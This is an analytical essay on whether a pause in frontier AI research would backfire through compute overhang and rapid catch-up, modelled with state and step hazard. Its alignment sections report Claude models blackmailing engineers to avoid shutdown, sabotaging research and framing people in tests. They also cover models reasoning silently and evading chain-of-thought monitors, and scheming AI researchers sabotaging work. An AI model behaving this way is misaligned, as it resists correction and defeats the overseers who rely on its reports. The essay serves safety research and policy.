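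Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, was an external pause, and industrial methods improved while it lasted. If the drinks industry had caught up suddenly, its costs should have fallen sharply in 1933. Heninger found no comparable cost figures from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price, but drinking habits are poor evidence about manufacturing.

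Commenters proposed warships as another case of catch-up. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s restricted battleships, and the United States then built aircraft carriers rapidly during the Second World War. Heninger checked data on total tonnage and found something like a catch-up for the US navy, perhaps for Italy's, and for no other great power. However, some of the data turned out to be wrong by as much as a factor of ten. The United States would also have built many carriers for the war with Japan whether or not it had signed a treaty.

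Heninger concluded that rapid catch-up is uncommon and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all. The search covered hundreds of graphs, but most contained no external pause and so can't show whether catch-up follows one. Among the handful of relevant cases, one shows a partial catch-up and the others are too poorly documented to settle much. The search is good evidence against treating a jump as the normal result of a pause, though it is weak evidence that AI progress would not jump.

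A commenter on the AI Impacts blog replied that research into the technology itself usually limits progress, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. A better engine is of little use without a car designed around it, and the first jet-powered record came five years after the first Boeing 707 entered service. An AI developer, however, can put more compute into a method it already has. Compute has supplied only about half of recent progress, so the reply is only partly right.

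### Chip demand and the investment boom

The overhang argument assumes that chip makers carry on as before during a pause. Heninger doubted this, because AI is one of the largest markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's own AI chips. Jet engine makers, by contrast, sold almost none of their engines for use in record-breaking cars, so it made little difference to them whether anyone was racing.

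A research pause would remove only part of the demand for AI chips. The five largest developers had less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 and used some of those to serve customers, so their research occupied well under half of the total. Buyers also seem likely to take any chips that a pause would free. Tsingyeh (2026), in the Chinese market commentary *History Cannot Foresee the Future of AI*, expects hardware to stay scarce until late 2027 or 2028 as businesses put AI to use, and notes that owners still keep Nvidia's old A100 chips busy. This is an investor's forecast, but several commenters on the 2023 essay similarly argued that demand for running existing models would keep growing through a pause.

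Even if demand for chips continues, the stock may not keep growing at the same rate. If the world's stock of chips grows 2.5x a year, buyers added 60 per cent of today's stock in the past year. The table shows how much three more years of purchases would add at different levels of spending, assuming a dollar buys 1.49x more computing power each year and no chips wear out.

| Yearly spending on AI chips during the pause | World stock after three years |
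|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 16x |
| Stays at last year's level | 5x |
| Falls to half of last year's level | 3x |
| Stops | No growth |

So a pause that only stopped spending from rising would cut the final stock by about two thirds. But even if spending halved, the stock would triple, so lower demand shrinks an overhang without removing it.

Spending on AI chips and data centres could fall a long way, because it depends on what investors expect. Liu reports revenue of $6.7 billion for OpenAI and more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. Together that is about $73 billion a year, less than a tenth of the nearly $1 trillion the world spends annually on AI chips and data centres. Other companies also earn money from AI, and revenue is growing fast.

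wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, published on 30 November, concludes that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little money or interest. On this view, rising investment drives AI in the short run and cheaper computing drives it in the long run. Investment depends on momentum, so if a pause broke the momentum, only the slower force would remain. wolajacy offers this as a reason not to pause, because superintelligence might then never arrive. But it also undermines the fear of a sudden jump. A pause that frightened investors away for years would leave developers without the money for a rapid return, so opponents of a pause can't give full weight to both objections at once.

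Recent markets give some evidence that investors are nervous. *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026) describes AI shares falling even as the technology improved, because investors had decided that spending on data centres was unsustainable. No general pause was in force, so the boom might end without one. But according to Long Yue's *Reflections of "AI Bears"*, Goldman Sachs raised its forecast of total data-centre spending to between $10 trillion and $12 trillion in late September, during OpenAI's second pause. A short halt at one company evidently didn't alarm the bank's analysts.

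A crash would not destroy the chips that companies had already installed, and data centres under construction might still open. Interest in AI might also survive. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that people would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time, because they would be unlikely to forget something so valuable. Investors' expectations would probably matter more than the pause itself. If investors were sure that the pause would end in six months, they would have good reason to keep building, but little hardware would accumulate in that time. Much more could accumulate over a pause of many years, but investors would be less willing to pay for it.

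### Overhang as a second-order effect

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* treats the delay itself as the first-order effect of a pause and catch-up as a second-order effect. Second-order effects sometimes outweigh first-order ones, but according to the essay, no one should assume so without specific evidence. A pause also has an obvious benefit if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during it.

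The essay considers a developer that could gain one point of capability a year for ten years, or gain nothing for nine years and then ten points in the tenth. The argument for smooth progress is that it gives people more time with powerful models. This assumes that danger begins at ten points rather than at seven or two, that the developer would gain all ten points in the last year, and that lessons from weaker models still apply to dangerous ones. The essay accepts the last assumption for the sake of argument but disputes that the developer would fully catch up, because a pause would reduce demand for chips, research, software and staff all at once, and the developer would have to rebuild many of these one after another.

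People who expect most useful safety research to happen just before superintelligence often expect that final stage to last only a couple of years, even without a pause. On that view, a pause loses valuable time only if developers then use up the overhang much faster, within months or perhaps a year. The essay calls this unlikely. But in the example of two four-month training steps, a developer would recover 1.4 years of progress in eight months, which suggests less confidence in that judgment.

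Whether AI would catch up after a pause depends largely on which research the pause stops. One commenter on the essay accepted its argument for a pause on all AI research but thought that capping only the largest training runs would leave about 90 per cent of the overhang problem in place. Another commenter calculated that a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute after three years, assuming three generations of chips, each four times better than the last. That estimate is far too high, since Epoch AI's measured rate gives a factor of only 3.3, but the error doesn't affect the distinction between capping training runs and pausing all research.

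The argument that AI would catch up slowly after a pause also applies mainly to training. A developer that already has a model able to do AI research can run more copies of it just by moving chips from serving customers to research, without new data, software or intermediate training runs.

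## How faster progress after a pause changes the risk

A developer that progressed quickly after a pause would move through several generations of AI in less time than it would have without the pause. According to the overhang objection, this speed is dangerous. Gan works through a case in which it lowers the risk, because the developer spends less time with each dangerous model before reaching the next. That result depends on an assumption about speed that may well be wrong, and a modest change to the assumption can reverse the result.

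### How the model works

Gan's model covers the takeoff period, using two milestones from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Capability (F) is 0 when AI fully automates software engineering and rises to 1 at the end of the period. Without a pause, this takes 18 months.

Compute doubles every six months, whatever anyone decides about research:

compute after t months = starting compute × 2^(t/6)

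Research speed is the amount by which F rises each month. It depends on how good the current model is at doing research and on how much compute the developer gives it:

speed = research productivity of the current model × √(compute used for research)

Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute makes research only twice as fast. Between the two milestones, productivity rises tenfold because better models do better research. Compute grows eightfold over the 18 months. Research at the end is therefore √8 × 10, or about 28, times as fast as at the start. A developer needs 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish.

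The monthly hazard is the sum of state hazard and step hazard:

hazard per month = h(F) + k(F) × speed

Here h is the monthly risk from having an AI model of capability F in the world, and k is the risk from each unit of further progress. Both grow with capability. In the full model, the sum falls as safety researchers learn more, but setting their knowledge to zero isolates the effect of speed.

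To get the cumulative hazard H, one can add up the hazard over months or over levels of capability. The second way is more revealing. A developer spends 1/speed months on each unit of capability, so

H = total over all levels of [h(F) / speed + k(F)]

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

Faster progress reduces state hazard, the risk that builds up while people live with each model, because they spend less time with each one. It doesn't change step hazard, the risk added by each move to a new model.

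Gan sets the scale so that an unpaused takeoff has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control over AI, which corresponds to a total hazard of H = 1.386. Half of this is state hazard and half is step hazard. Three quarters of the total falls in the last three months, when capability rises from one half to one.

### A pause that teaches nothing

Suppose a developer stops capability research for 12 months just as takeoff begins, and nobody learns anything about safety in that time. Only state hazard remains, and it is low, at 0.00235 a month, because the developer's model is the weakest it will have during takeoff. The pause adds 12 × 0.00235 = 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard.

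Meanwhile the developer's compute quadruples, so research restarts at twice its former speed. How long does that advantage last? At any given capability, research speed doubles every 12 months, so the research effort a developer can put in by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. A developer that does nothing for the first 12 months misses one unit of effort and has to make it up later. If it would have reached some capability in month t, it now reaches it in month t′, where

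2^(t′/12) = 2^(t/12) + 1

speed compared with no pause = 1 + 2^(−t/12)

The developer reaches the final milestone in month 23.2 instead of month 18, so it has recovered nearly seven of the 12 months lost to the pause. At the first level of capability, it progresses twice as fast as it would have without the pause, but this falls to 35 per cent faster at the last level, because by then it is only about five months late and so has less extra compute.

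The time spent at each level therefore falls by a half at the start and by about a quarter at the end. Weighted by where the danger lies, state hazard falls by 29 per cent, which is 0.201. The developer crosses the same levels as before, so step hazard cancels out, and the change in cumulative hazard is

exposure while waiting − exposure saved afterwards = 0.0282 − 0.201 = −0.173

The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 per cent.

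A later pause is riskier because the developer has a more dangerous model during the wait. By month 12.8, AI has covered about a third of the capability range, and the current model is more than nine times as hazardous per month as the first one. A 12-month pause starting then adds as much exposure as it removes, and starting any later raises the risk. A pause starting at month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points.

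In this model, the pause helps only because hardware keeps growing. If compute also stood still for the 12 months, the developer would resume where it left off and cross every later level at the old speed. Nothing would then offset the 0.0282, which would raise the probability of catastrophe to 75.7 per cent, slightly higher than with no pause. Anything else that prevented catch-up, such as engineers leaving the field, would have the same effect. A permanent slowdown has no burst of speed to offset the longer exposure, and Gan finds that holding research to 7.7 per cent of compute throughout would raise the probability by 5.4 points if safety research achieved nothing.

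### What the 4.72 points depend on

The 75 per cent is a judgment that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a much lower figure, 25 per cent, for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. A lower figure reduces every hazard by the same proportion, so the pause still removes about an eighth of the total hazard. The pause would lower a probability of 25 per cent by 2.7 percentage points and one of 10 per cent by 1.2.

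The benefit of a pause also depends on how long takeoff lasts and how fast compute grows. If takeoff lasted 36 months without a pause, the same 12-month pause would lower the probability by only 2.3 percentage points. Compute that doubles every six months quadruples in a year, but the world's stock of AI chips seems to be heading towards growth of 2.5x a year. At that rate, with an 18-month takeoff, the pause would lower the probability by about 3.6 points.

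The concentration of danger near the end of takeoff matters more than either of these. If every model carried the same state hazard per month, only the total time would count, and the pause would raise the risk because it makes takeoff end 5.2 months later. In the scenario, the pause lowers the risk because the developer accepts 12 months with a fairly harmless model in exchange for a few weeks less with very dangerous ones. Gan's assumption that danger is concentrated this way is plausible, since a more capable model can do more damage, but nobody has measured how steeply the danger rises.

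The calculation also leaves out any risk after AI reaches the final milestone, on the reasoning that an AI that outperforms top experts and is still under control could help make its successors safe. Someone who expects the danger to continue would see less advantage in hurrying through the last stages.

### If risk rises faster than speed

An extreme case tests the assumption about step hazard. If AI went overnight from automating software engineering to surpassing every expert, state hazard would have no time to accumulate. Only step hazard would remain, and the chance of catastrophe would be 50 per cent. The model therefore implies that an overnight leap is much safer than an 18-month takeoff, which few people who worry about fast takeoffs would accept.

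This happens because monthly step hazard is exactly proportional to speed. A developer that moves twice as fast runs twice the risk each month for half as many months. Gan's companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes the same assumption. Another companion, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), attributes step hazard to "destabilizing transitions during rapid capability jumps". That wording suggests that moving faster changes the total risk, but the paper's formula still makes step hazard proportional to speed.

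A more general formula lets the monthly step hazard grow as speed to some power p:

step hazard per month = k(F) × speed^p

step hazard per unit of capability = k(F) × speed^(p − 1)

If p = 1, speed drops out of the second line, which is Gan's assumption. If p = 1.5, doubling the speed raises the risk of each unit of progress by about 41 per cent, and if p = 2, it doubles that risk. If p is below 1, faster progress lowers the risk of each unit.

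In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a formula of this kind to study whether faster technological progress in general endangers civilisation. They find that if safety policy stays the same, speeding up raises the cumulative risk from new technology only when the exponent is above 1. At exactly 1, speed makes no difference, as in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, where each new technology is one pull of the trigger and the timing of the pulls doesn't matter. Stopping permanently always minimises this kind of risk because later technologies are never developed, a benefit that a temporary pause doesn't have.

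The next table applies three values of p to Gan's scenario. In every row, an unpaused takeoff still has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, pauses start at the beginning of takeoff, and researchers learn nothing from them. The last two columns give the change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points.

| Exponent p | Effect of doubling speed on the risk per unit of capability | 12-month pause | 36-month pause |
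|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −4.7 | −13.3 |
| 1.5 | 41% higher | −1.1 | +5.4 |
| 2 | Doubled | +2.7 | +19.9 |

A one-year pause stops helping when p reaches about 1.6, and a three-year pause when p reaches about 1.35. The longer pause is more sensitive to p because research restarts much faster after it. After three years, compute in the model has grown 64-fold, so research restarts at eight times its former speed and the whole takeoff takes less than four months. If compute grew 2.5x a year instead, it would be about 16 times larger after three years and research would restart at four times its former speed, so both the possible gain and harm would be smaller.

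Faster progress can lower or raise risk because the risk of each unit of capability is h/speed + k × speed^(p − 1). The first term falls with speed and, if p is above 1, the second rises, so risk is lowest at an intermediate speed. In Gan's scenario the two terms are equal at the unpaused pace. If p = 2, that pace is already the safest. If p = 1.5, the safest speed is 1.6 times the unpaused pace, and any faster speed up to 2.6 times is still safer than not speeding up. Speeds after a one-year pause fall within that range, but after a three-year pause they are 3.5 to eight times the unpaused pace, well above it.

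After a three-year halt, slow catch-up runs at 1.7 times normal speed and fast catch-up at 6.6 times. By the same arithmetic, with p = 1.5, slow catch-up lowers the risk per unit of capability by about 5 per cent, while fast catch-up raises it by 36 per cent.

These figures also depend on the even split between state and step hazard. With p = 1.5, a one-year pause raises the total hazard if state hazard makes up less than about 43 per cent of it. So someone who thinks the main danger comes from creating a new kind of AI rather than from living with it afterwards should worry more about a fast restart.

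Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed. Gan also cites the AI Futures Project, which fears that if an international agreement leaves chips idle, takeoff could be very fast when the agreement lapses. Bostrom, whose models often support a short pause just before full deployment, thinks a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

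### The general case for moving quickly

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised version of their paper, conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". They argue that stopping growth isn't safe because dangerous technologies already exist, and that faster growth makes people richer sooner, which makes them more willing to pay for safety.

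The second reason can outweigh a moderate increase in risk from speed. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a government balances safety against consumption optimally. Once it has begun to restrict risky technology, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as the exponent is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). Here β measures how strongly a sacrifice of consumption reduces the hazard, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If both are 2, the limit is 3 instead of 1, and acceleration would no longer raise risk even in the bottom row of the table.

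Applying this result to a burst of progress after an AI pause would be a mistake. The result assumes the best possible policy, which a government surprised by a four-month takeoff would be unlikely to have. It also assumes that one safety measure can cover several risky developments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many biological experiments are under way. They contrast this with protective equipment, which every laboratory needs for itself. Testing AI models seems closer to protective equipment, since each new model needs its own tests. Finally, their main argument concerns speeding up all technology together, whereas an AI pause would not change how fast vaccines and other defences improve.

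2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the revised paper, draws the much stronger conclusion that freezing progress while danger exists "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". That is true of a permanent freeze with a constant hazard, but it has little bearing on a year's pause, which carries a risk of under 3 per cent at the initial hazard in Gan's scenario. The commentary also quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for the overhang worry. They write that faster growth increases the risk from new technology if hazard is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", which means that p is greater than 1 in the formula above.

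### Why speed might be dangerous in itself

The most concrete reason is that tests take time and can't begin until there is a model to test. Suppose a developer needs six weeks to examine each new model before trusting it with research, and a new model normally arrives every three months. At one and a half times the speed, a model arrives every two months and the developer can still finish its tests. At three times the speed, a model arrives every month, and the developer has to either wait or use a model it hasn't finished examining. In this example, speeding up is tolerable until models arrive faster than the developer can test them, and then it becomes dangerous, so no single value of p would describe the effect of speed well.

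Repairs also take time. OpenAI's September 2026 pause lasted eleven days, a small delay in an ordinary year. In Gan's scenario, after a 12-month pause, AI crosses the upper half of the capability range in about 64 days, and a similar repair would take up about a sixth of that time. A developer in a race would be tempted to skip the repair.

The pause shortens that final stretch from 2.9 months to 2.1. Gan's calculation counts the three and a half weeks removed as a benefit, because people spend less time exposed to the most dangerous models. Others would count them as a loss, because people could have used those weeks to discover that a model was deceiving them and shut it down. Both views can be right, depending on the danger. Fewer days are better if a model looks every day for a way to escape, but if the developer uses one untrustworthy model to build the next, safety depends on whether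 anyone discovers in time that the model can't be trusted.

Governments and other institutions are slower still. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that if AI begins to speed up its own development, there may be "very little calendar time" to react and make good decisions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere. In 17 transcripts, participants raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Some participants cited technical limits as a reason to doubt that growth would be explosive. The interviews show that the worry is common among people who know the field, but not how much more dangerous a doubling of speed would be.

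A pause also helps slow institutions in one respect, because even with catch-up, every level of capability arrives later than it would have. In Gan's scenario, the delay is 12 months at the start of takeoff and about five months at the end. Anything that improves with time, such as a law going through parliament or the training of inspectors, will be further along at each level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example in which protection improves at a fixed rate, regardless of technology. Civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely if technology grows slowly enough, but catastrophe is certain if it grows too fast. The danger in that example comes from technology arriving early, and a pause still delays AI even with the faster progress afterwards.

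So a fast restart is most harmful to work that people can only do once a particular model exists, such as examining that model. They can write the rules for testing, hire the testers and build secure data centres during the pause. The more of the necessary work has to wait for the model, the higher p is likely to be.

A regulator who doesn't know p could limit the speed of progress after the pause. If the developer had to continue at the pace it would have kept without a pause, the stored hardware would not affect the risk. A 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 0.7 points and a 36-month pause by 2.0, whatever the value of p. For the longer pause, the limit gives up a possible 13.3-point reduction in risk to avoid a possible 19.9-point increase. With the limit in place, the pause would only add risk unless people used the time to learn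 something that makes later models safer.

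## What alignment research gains from the delay

People need to learn very little from an early pause to make it worthwhile. In Gan's scenario, the model in use at the start of takeoff carries a hazard of 0.00235 a month, and the hazard still to come adds up to 1.386. Even if the developer then returns to its old pace, a month of waiting lowers total hazard if that month's safety research cuts later hazard by more than 0.00235 / 1.386, or about 0.17 per cent. Gan puts the reduction from a month of research at 8.3 per cent, about fifty times as much. That figure rests on judgement, and it assumes that what researchers learn from today's models will still protect against much stronger ones.

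### Belrose's argument against pausing

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, argued in the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would do little for alignment research. This research tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so developers have to watch how a model behaves, try a correction and check whether it works. A pause in 2023 would have confined researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose thought developers could already align those models quite well, so researchers would have had little left to correct.

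Alignment research also overlaps with capability research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model give more of the kind they prefer. This made language models better behaved and also far more useful, so a rule strict enough to stop models from becoming more useful might also stop them from becoming better behaved. Belrose expected governments to require approval for safety experiments in case they made models stronger, which would slow safety research much as drug regulation slows medicine.

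Belrose's evidence came from the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. Belrose predicted that a pause would bring another such "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

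A pause would leave researchers with every model that developers had already built, so the failure of theory without models doesn't show that work on existing models would fail too. Critics also doubted that GPT-4 was aligned in the sense that matters. A model can learn to play a polite character, so its politeness is weak evidence of how it would act with more power.

*Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, counts extra time for alignment research as a benefit of a pause. It agrees with Belrose that technical work goes better when researchers can experiment on advanced models, so it prefers a "surgical pause", timed for when such models exist, to an immediate six-month halt. The two sides disagreed more about how much researchers could still learn without stronger models than about whether such models help.

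### Whether findings carry over to new situations

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure in the company's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' alignment training had consisted of conversations without tool use. That was enough while people mostly chatted with models, but not once models began to act on their own. Belrose has a point here, because researchers who had only GPT-4 and its chat window might never have found the problem.

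Anthropic, however, found the remedy by experimenting on models it already had. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of test runs, averaged across tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these to about 1 per cent. Examples in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice worked equally well with a twenty-eighth of the data.

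Training on the advice data improved the models' results on separate automated audits, but training on the temptations themselves did not. Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the temptations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A developer that looked only at the original tests would have thought both methods had worked.

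Another approach used documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about AIs acting well. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

All this counts against the prediction of a winter. Kutasov and colleagues trained the same few models repeatedly and found out which lessons generalise, without needing a stronger model. Anthropic then used the methods on its later models, which are better aligned. It also changed other parts of their training, so we can't tell from the improvement how much these methods contributed.

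How a model generalises from alignment training can also depend on what it learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. Researchers can therefore steer how alignment training generalises, but they can't predict the result from its examples alone.

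### Whether they carry over to stronger models

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considered most current language models fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Good results on today's models won't do much to reassure someone who holds that view.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. This widely used safety method is already losing some of its value. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If researchers had spent a pause perfecting ways to read written reasoning, the next few generations of models could have made much of that work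 obsolete.

Lindsey leads research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Belrose had been optimistic about alignment partly because developers can inspect and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Developers do not yet fully understand their models despite this access. Anthropic's team used to aim to explain completely how its models work, and now concentrates on research that could help with safety within six to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

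During a pause, models would not get any better at reasoning silently, and researchers could work on tools that read a model's internal activity directly. The urgency that drew Anthropic's team away from its long-term programme would also ease. But researchers could test the new tools only on existing models, and would not know until after the pause whether the tools still worked on the next ones.

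### AI systems as alignment researchers

*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* raises the possibility that alignment will need a lot of work in a short time, in which case humans may be too few and too slow to do it alone. A research-only pause would give human researchers more time, and the growing stock of chips could run more automated researchers alongside them.

Automated alignment researchers already exist. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. People would face the same difficulty if they had to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that nine of them working in parallel reached a score of 0.97,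 where 1 means that the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. This took 800 hours of agents' work and cost about $18,000.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a second, broader experiment, in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to bypass a model's safeguards. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and trying them on a small model. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected any method that copied behaviour from a stronger model. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a further test the agents didn't know about.

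The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. If training data grows in proportion to model size, a model 4.7 times larger takes about 22 times the compute to train, which is roughly two years' growth in the largest training runs. This is direct evidence that alignment methods can carry over to bigger models, although most of the models the agents trained were small, with two to seven billion parameters. Larger models of this kind may not differ from smaller ones in the ways that make people worry about superintelligence.

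For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20 per cent. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could improve their methods after each result and the humans could not. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

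Both experiments used problems whose solutions could be scored. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can measure and left out harder tasks, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. When the agents aimed at a single test instead of several, their methods did not generalise. *Can we safely automate alignment research* identifies evaluation as a central difficulty, because people have to judge work they may not fully understand. Evaluation is even harder if the AI doing the research is scheming, meaning that it hides its aims and may sabotage the work.

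More hardware does little to reduce that difficulty. At the first experiment's cost of $22 an hour, a million dollars buys about 45,000 hours of automated research, more than 20 years of full-time work for one person. Small experiments are already cheap, so four times as many chips would mainly allow more attempts at problems that researchers can already score. The extra chips would help more with experiments on large models. Chen and colleagues also ran 24 agents for a week on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and similar work on the largest commercial models would cost far more.

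### Learning first and replaying development afterwards

Gan's model shows what a developer could gain by giving its spare hardware to safety. Half of normal learning about safety needs no dedicated chips, because a developer learns something just by studying the models its customers use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of chips devoted to safety research, which is normally 5 per cent:

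learning speed compared with normal = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

The next table applies this to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, using Gan's figure of 8.3 per cent a month for normal learning.

| Use of chips during the pause | Learning speed | Months to halve later hazard | Later hazard left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety research, all chips serve customers | 0.5x | 16.1 | 60% |
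| Usual 5% for safety | 1x | 8.0 | 36% |
| Research chips move to safety, 55% in all | 2.2x | 3.7 | 11% |
| All chips for safety | 2.7x | 2.9 | 6% |

If a company used the chips freed by a pause only for serving more customers, it would therefore learn less about safety than before. Returns from adding chips also diminish quickly, since 20 times as many chips make learning only 2.7 times as fast.

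In the policy that Gan calls learn-then-replay, the developer spends a year using all its chips for safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken without the pause, 12 months late. Its compute quadruples over that year. Each stage of the path takes the same number of chips as it would have without the pause, but those chips are now a quarter as large a share of the total. Capability research therefore needs one eighth of the developer's compute instead of half, leaving seven eighths for safety. Because the developer keeps to its old pace, there is no burst of progress after the pause.

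Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a cap on monthly risk and a maximum delay of 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. The cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, merely having the final model in the world would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the cap. Even if a developer did nothing but safety research throughout, it would need:

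reduction needed, as a logarithm: ln 57 ≈ 4.05

fastest learning: 0.0861 × 2.74 ≈ 0.236 a month

time needed: 4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

The 18 months of unpaused takeoff plus the 12 months of delay leave 30 months for safety research. A policy can keep both promises only if that research is at least 17.2 / 30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes.

Learn-then-replay needs somewhat higher productivity because the developer also has to build the models. Moving to the final model at full pace doubles the hazard, which raises the required reduction to 4.74. At Gan's assumed productivity, the developer would accumulate a reduction of 2.83 in the year of learning and 4.02 during the replay, for a total of 6.85. The policy therefore works if productivity is at least 0.69 (4.74 / 6.85) of the assumed value. Gan doesn't know whether some other policy would succeed if productivity is between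 0.57 and 0.69 of that value.

With productivity at 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with 75 per cent for full-speed development, but that figure assumes the higher productivity. At 0.69, the same formulas give about 88 per cent for full-speed development, so the comparison if anything understates how much the policy reduces the risk.

Hardware growth accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement. If the developer's hardware had not grown during the year of learning, the replay would take half of its chips, leaving less for safety, and the threshold would rise from 0.69 to about 0.78. If hardware grew 2.5x a year, which is closer to where growth in the world's stock of chips is heading, the threshold would be about 0.71. These figures may understate how much hardware growth helps, because learning in Gan's main scenario depends on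 the share of chips that safety research gets, not the number. If the number mattered in the same way as the share, a fourfold increase would double the part of learning that uses chips.

The policy would badly hurt a business, because its customers would get nothing until takeoff ended, 30 months after it began. They would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services, and all of the value of the first two years' services. Gan nevertheless assumes the developer's compute keeps doubling every six months. A company with no customers for that long would struggle to pay for the compute, so somebody else, probably a government, would have to.

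Customers lose less under another version, which is available if the regulator can be sure that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. The developer learns for 7.5 months, then divides its chips between capability research (21 per cent), safety (40 per cent) and customers (39 per cent). Customers lose 4.1 per cent of five years' value, and the chance of catastrophe is again 8 per cent. But a developer that learned for a full year and then went back to using only 5 per cent of its chips for safety could not keep the promise, because it would need productivity of 1.08.

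### Nobody has measured safety productivity

This calculation depends on the 8.3 per cent, which comes from a forecasting group's judgement about a different policy, not from any observation of safety research. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of outside assessors with power to cap each company's risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause with hardware held constant and worked out how much researchers would have to learn each month to produce the same fall. The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 are fractions of the 8.3 per cent, so they depend on the same judgement.

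The next table shows the results of a year's learning and a replay at lower productivities, calculated with Gan's formulas. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent in every row.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's figure | Chance of catastrophe with learn-then-replay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | about 12% |
| 0.25 | about 34% |
| 0.1 | about 58% |
| 0 | 76% |

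Even at a tenth of the assumed productivity, the chance falls by about 17 points. A regulator who doubts that researchers can meet a strict cap may therefore still have good reason to pause. The table does not show which row is correct.

Test results can't fill the gap, because they measure how often a model misbehaves in tests, whereas Gan's cap concerns the hazard from the final model. Cutting the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 1 per cent halves it about four and a half times, and the cap requires 5.8 halvings of the hazard, but this doesn't show that Anthropic was most of the way to meeting the cap. Training on the temptations brought the same fall in the test rate without making the model safer on separate audits.

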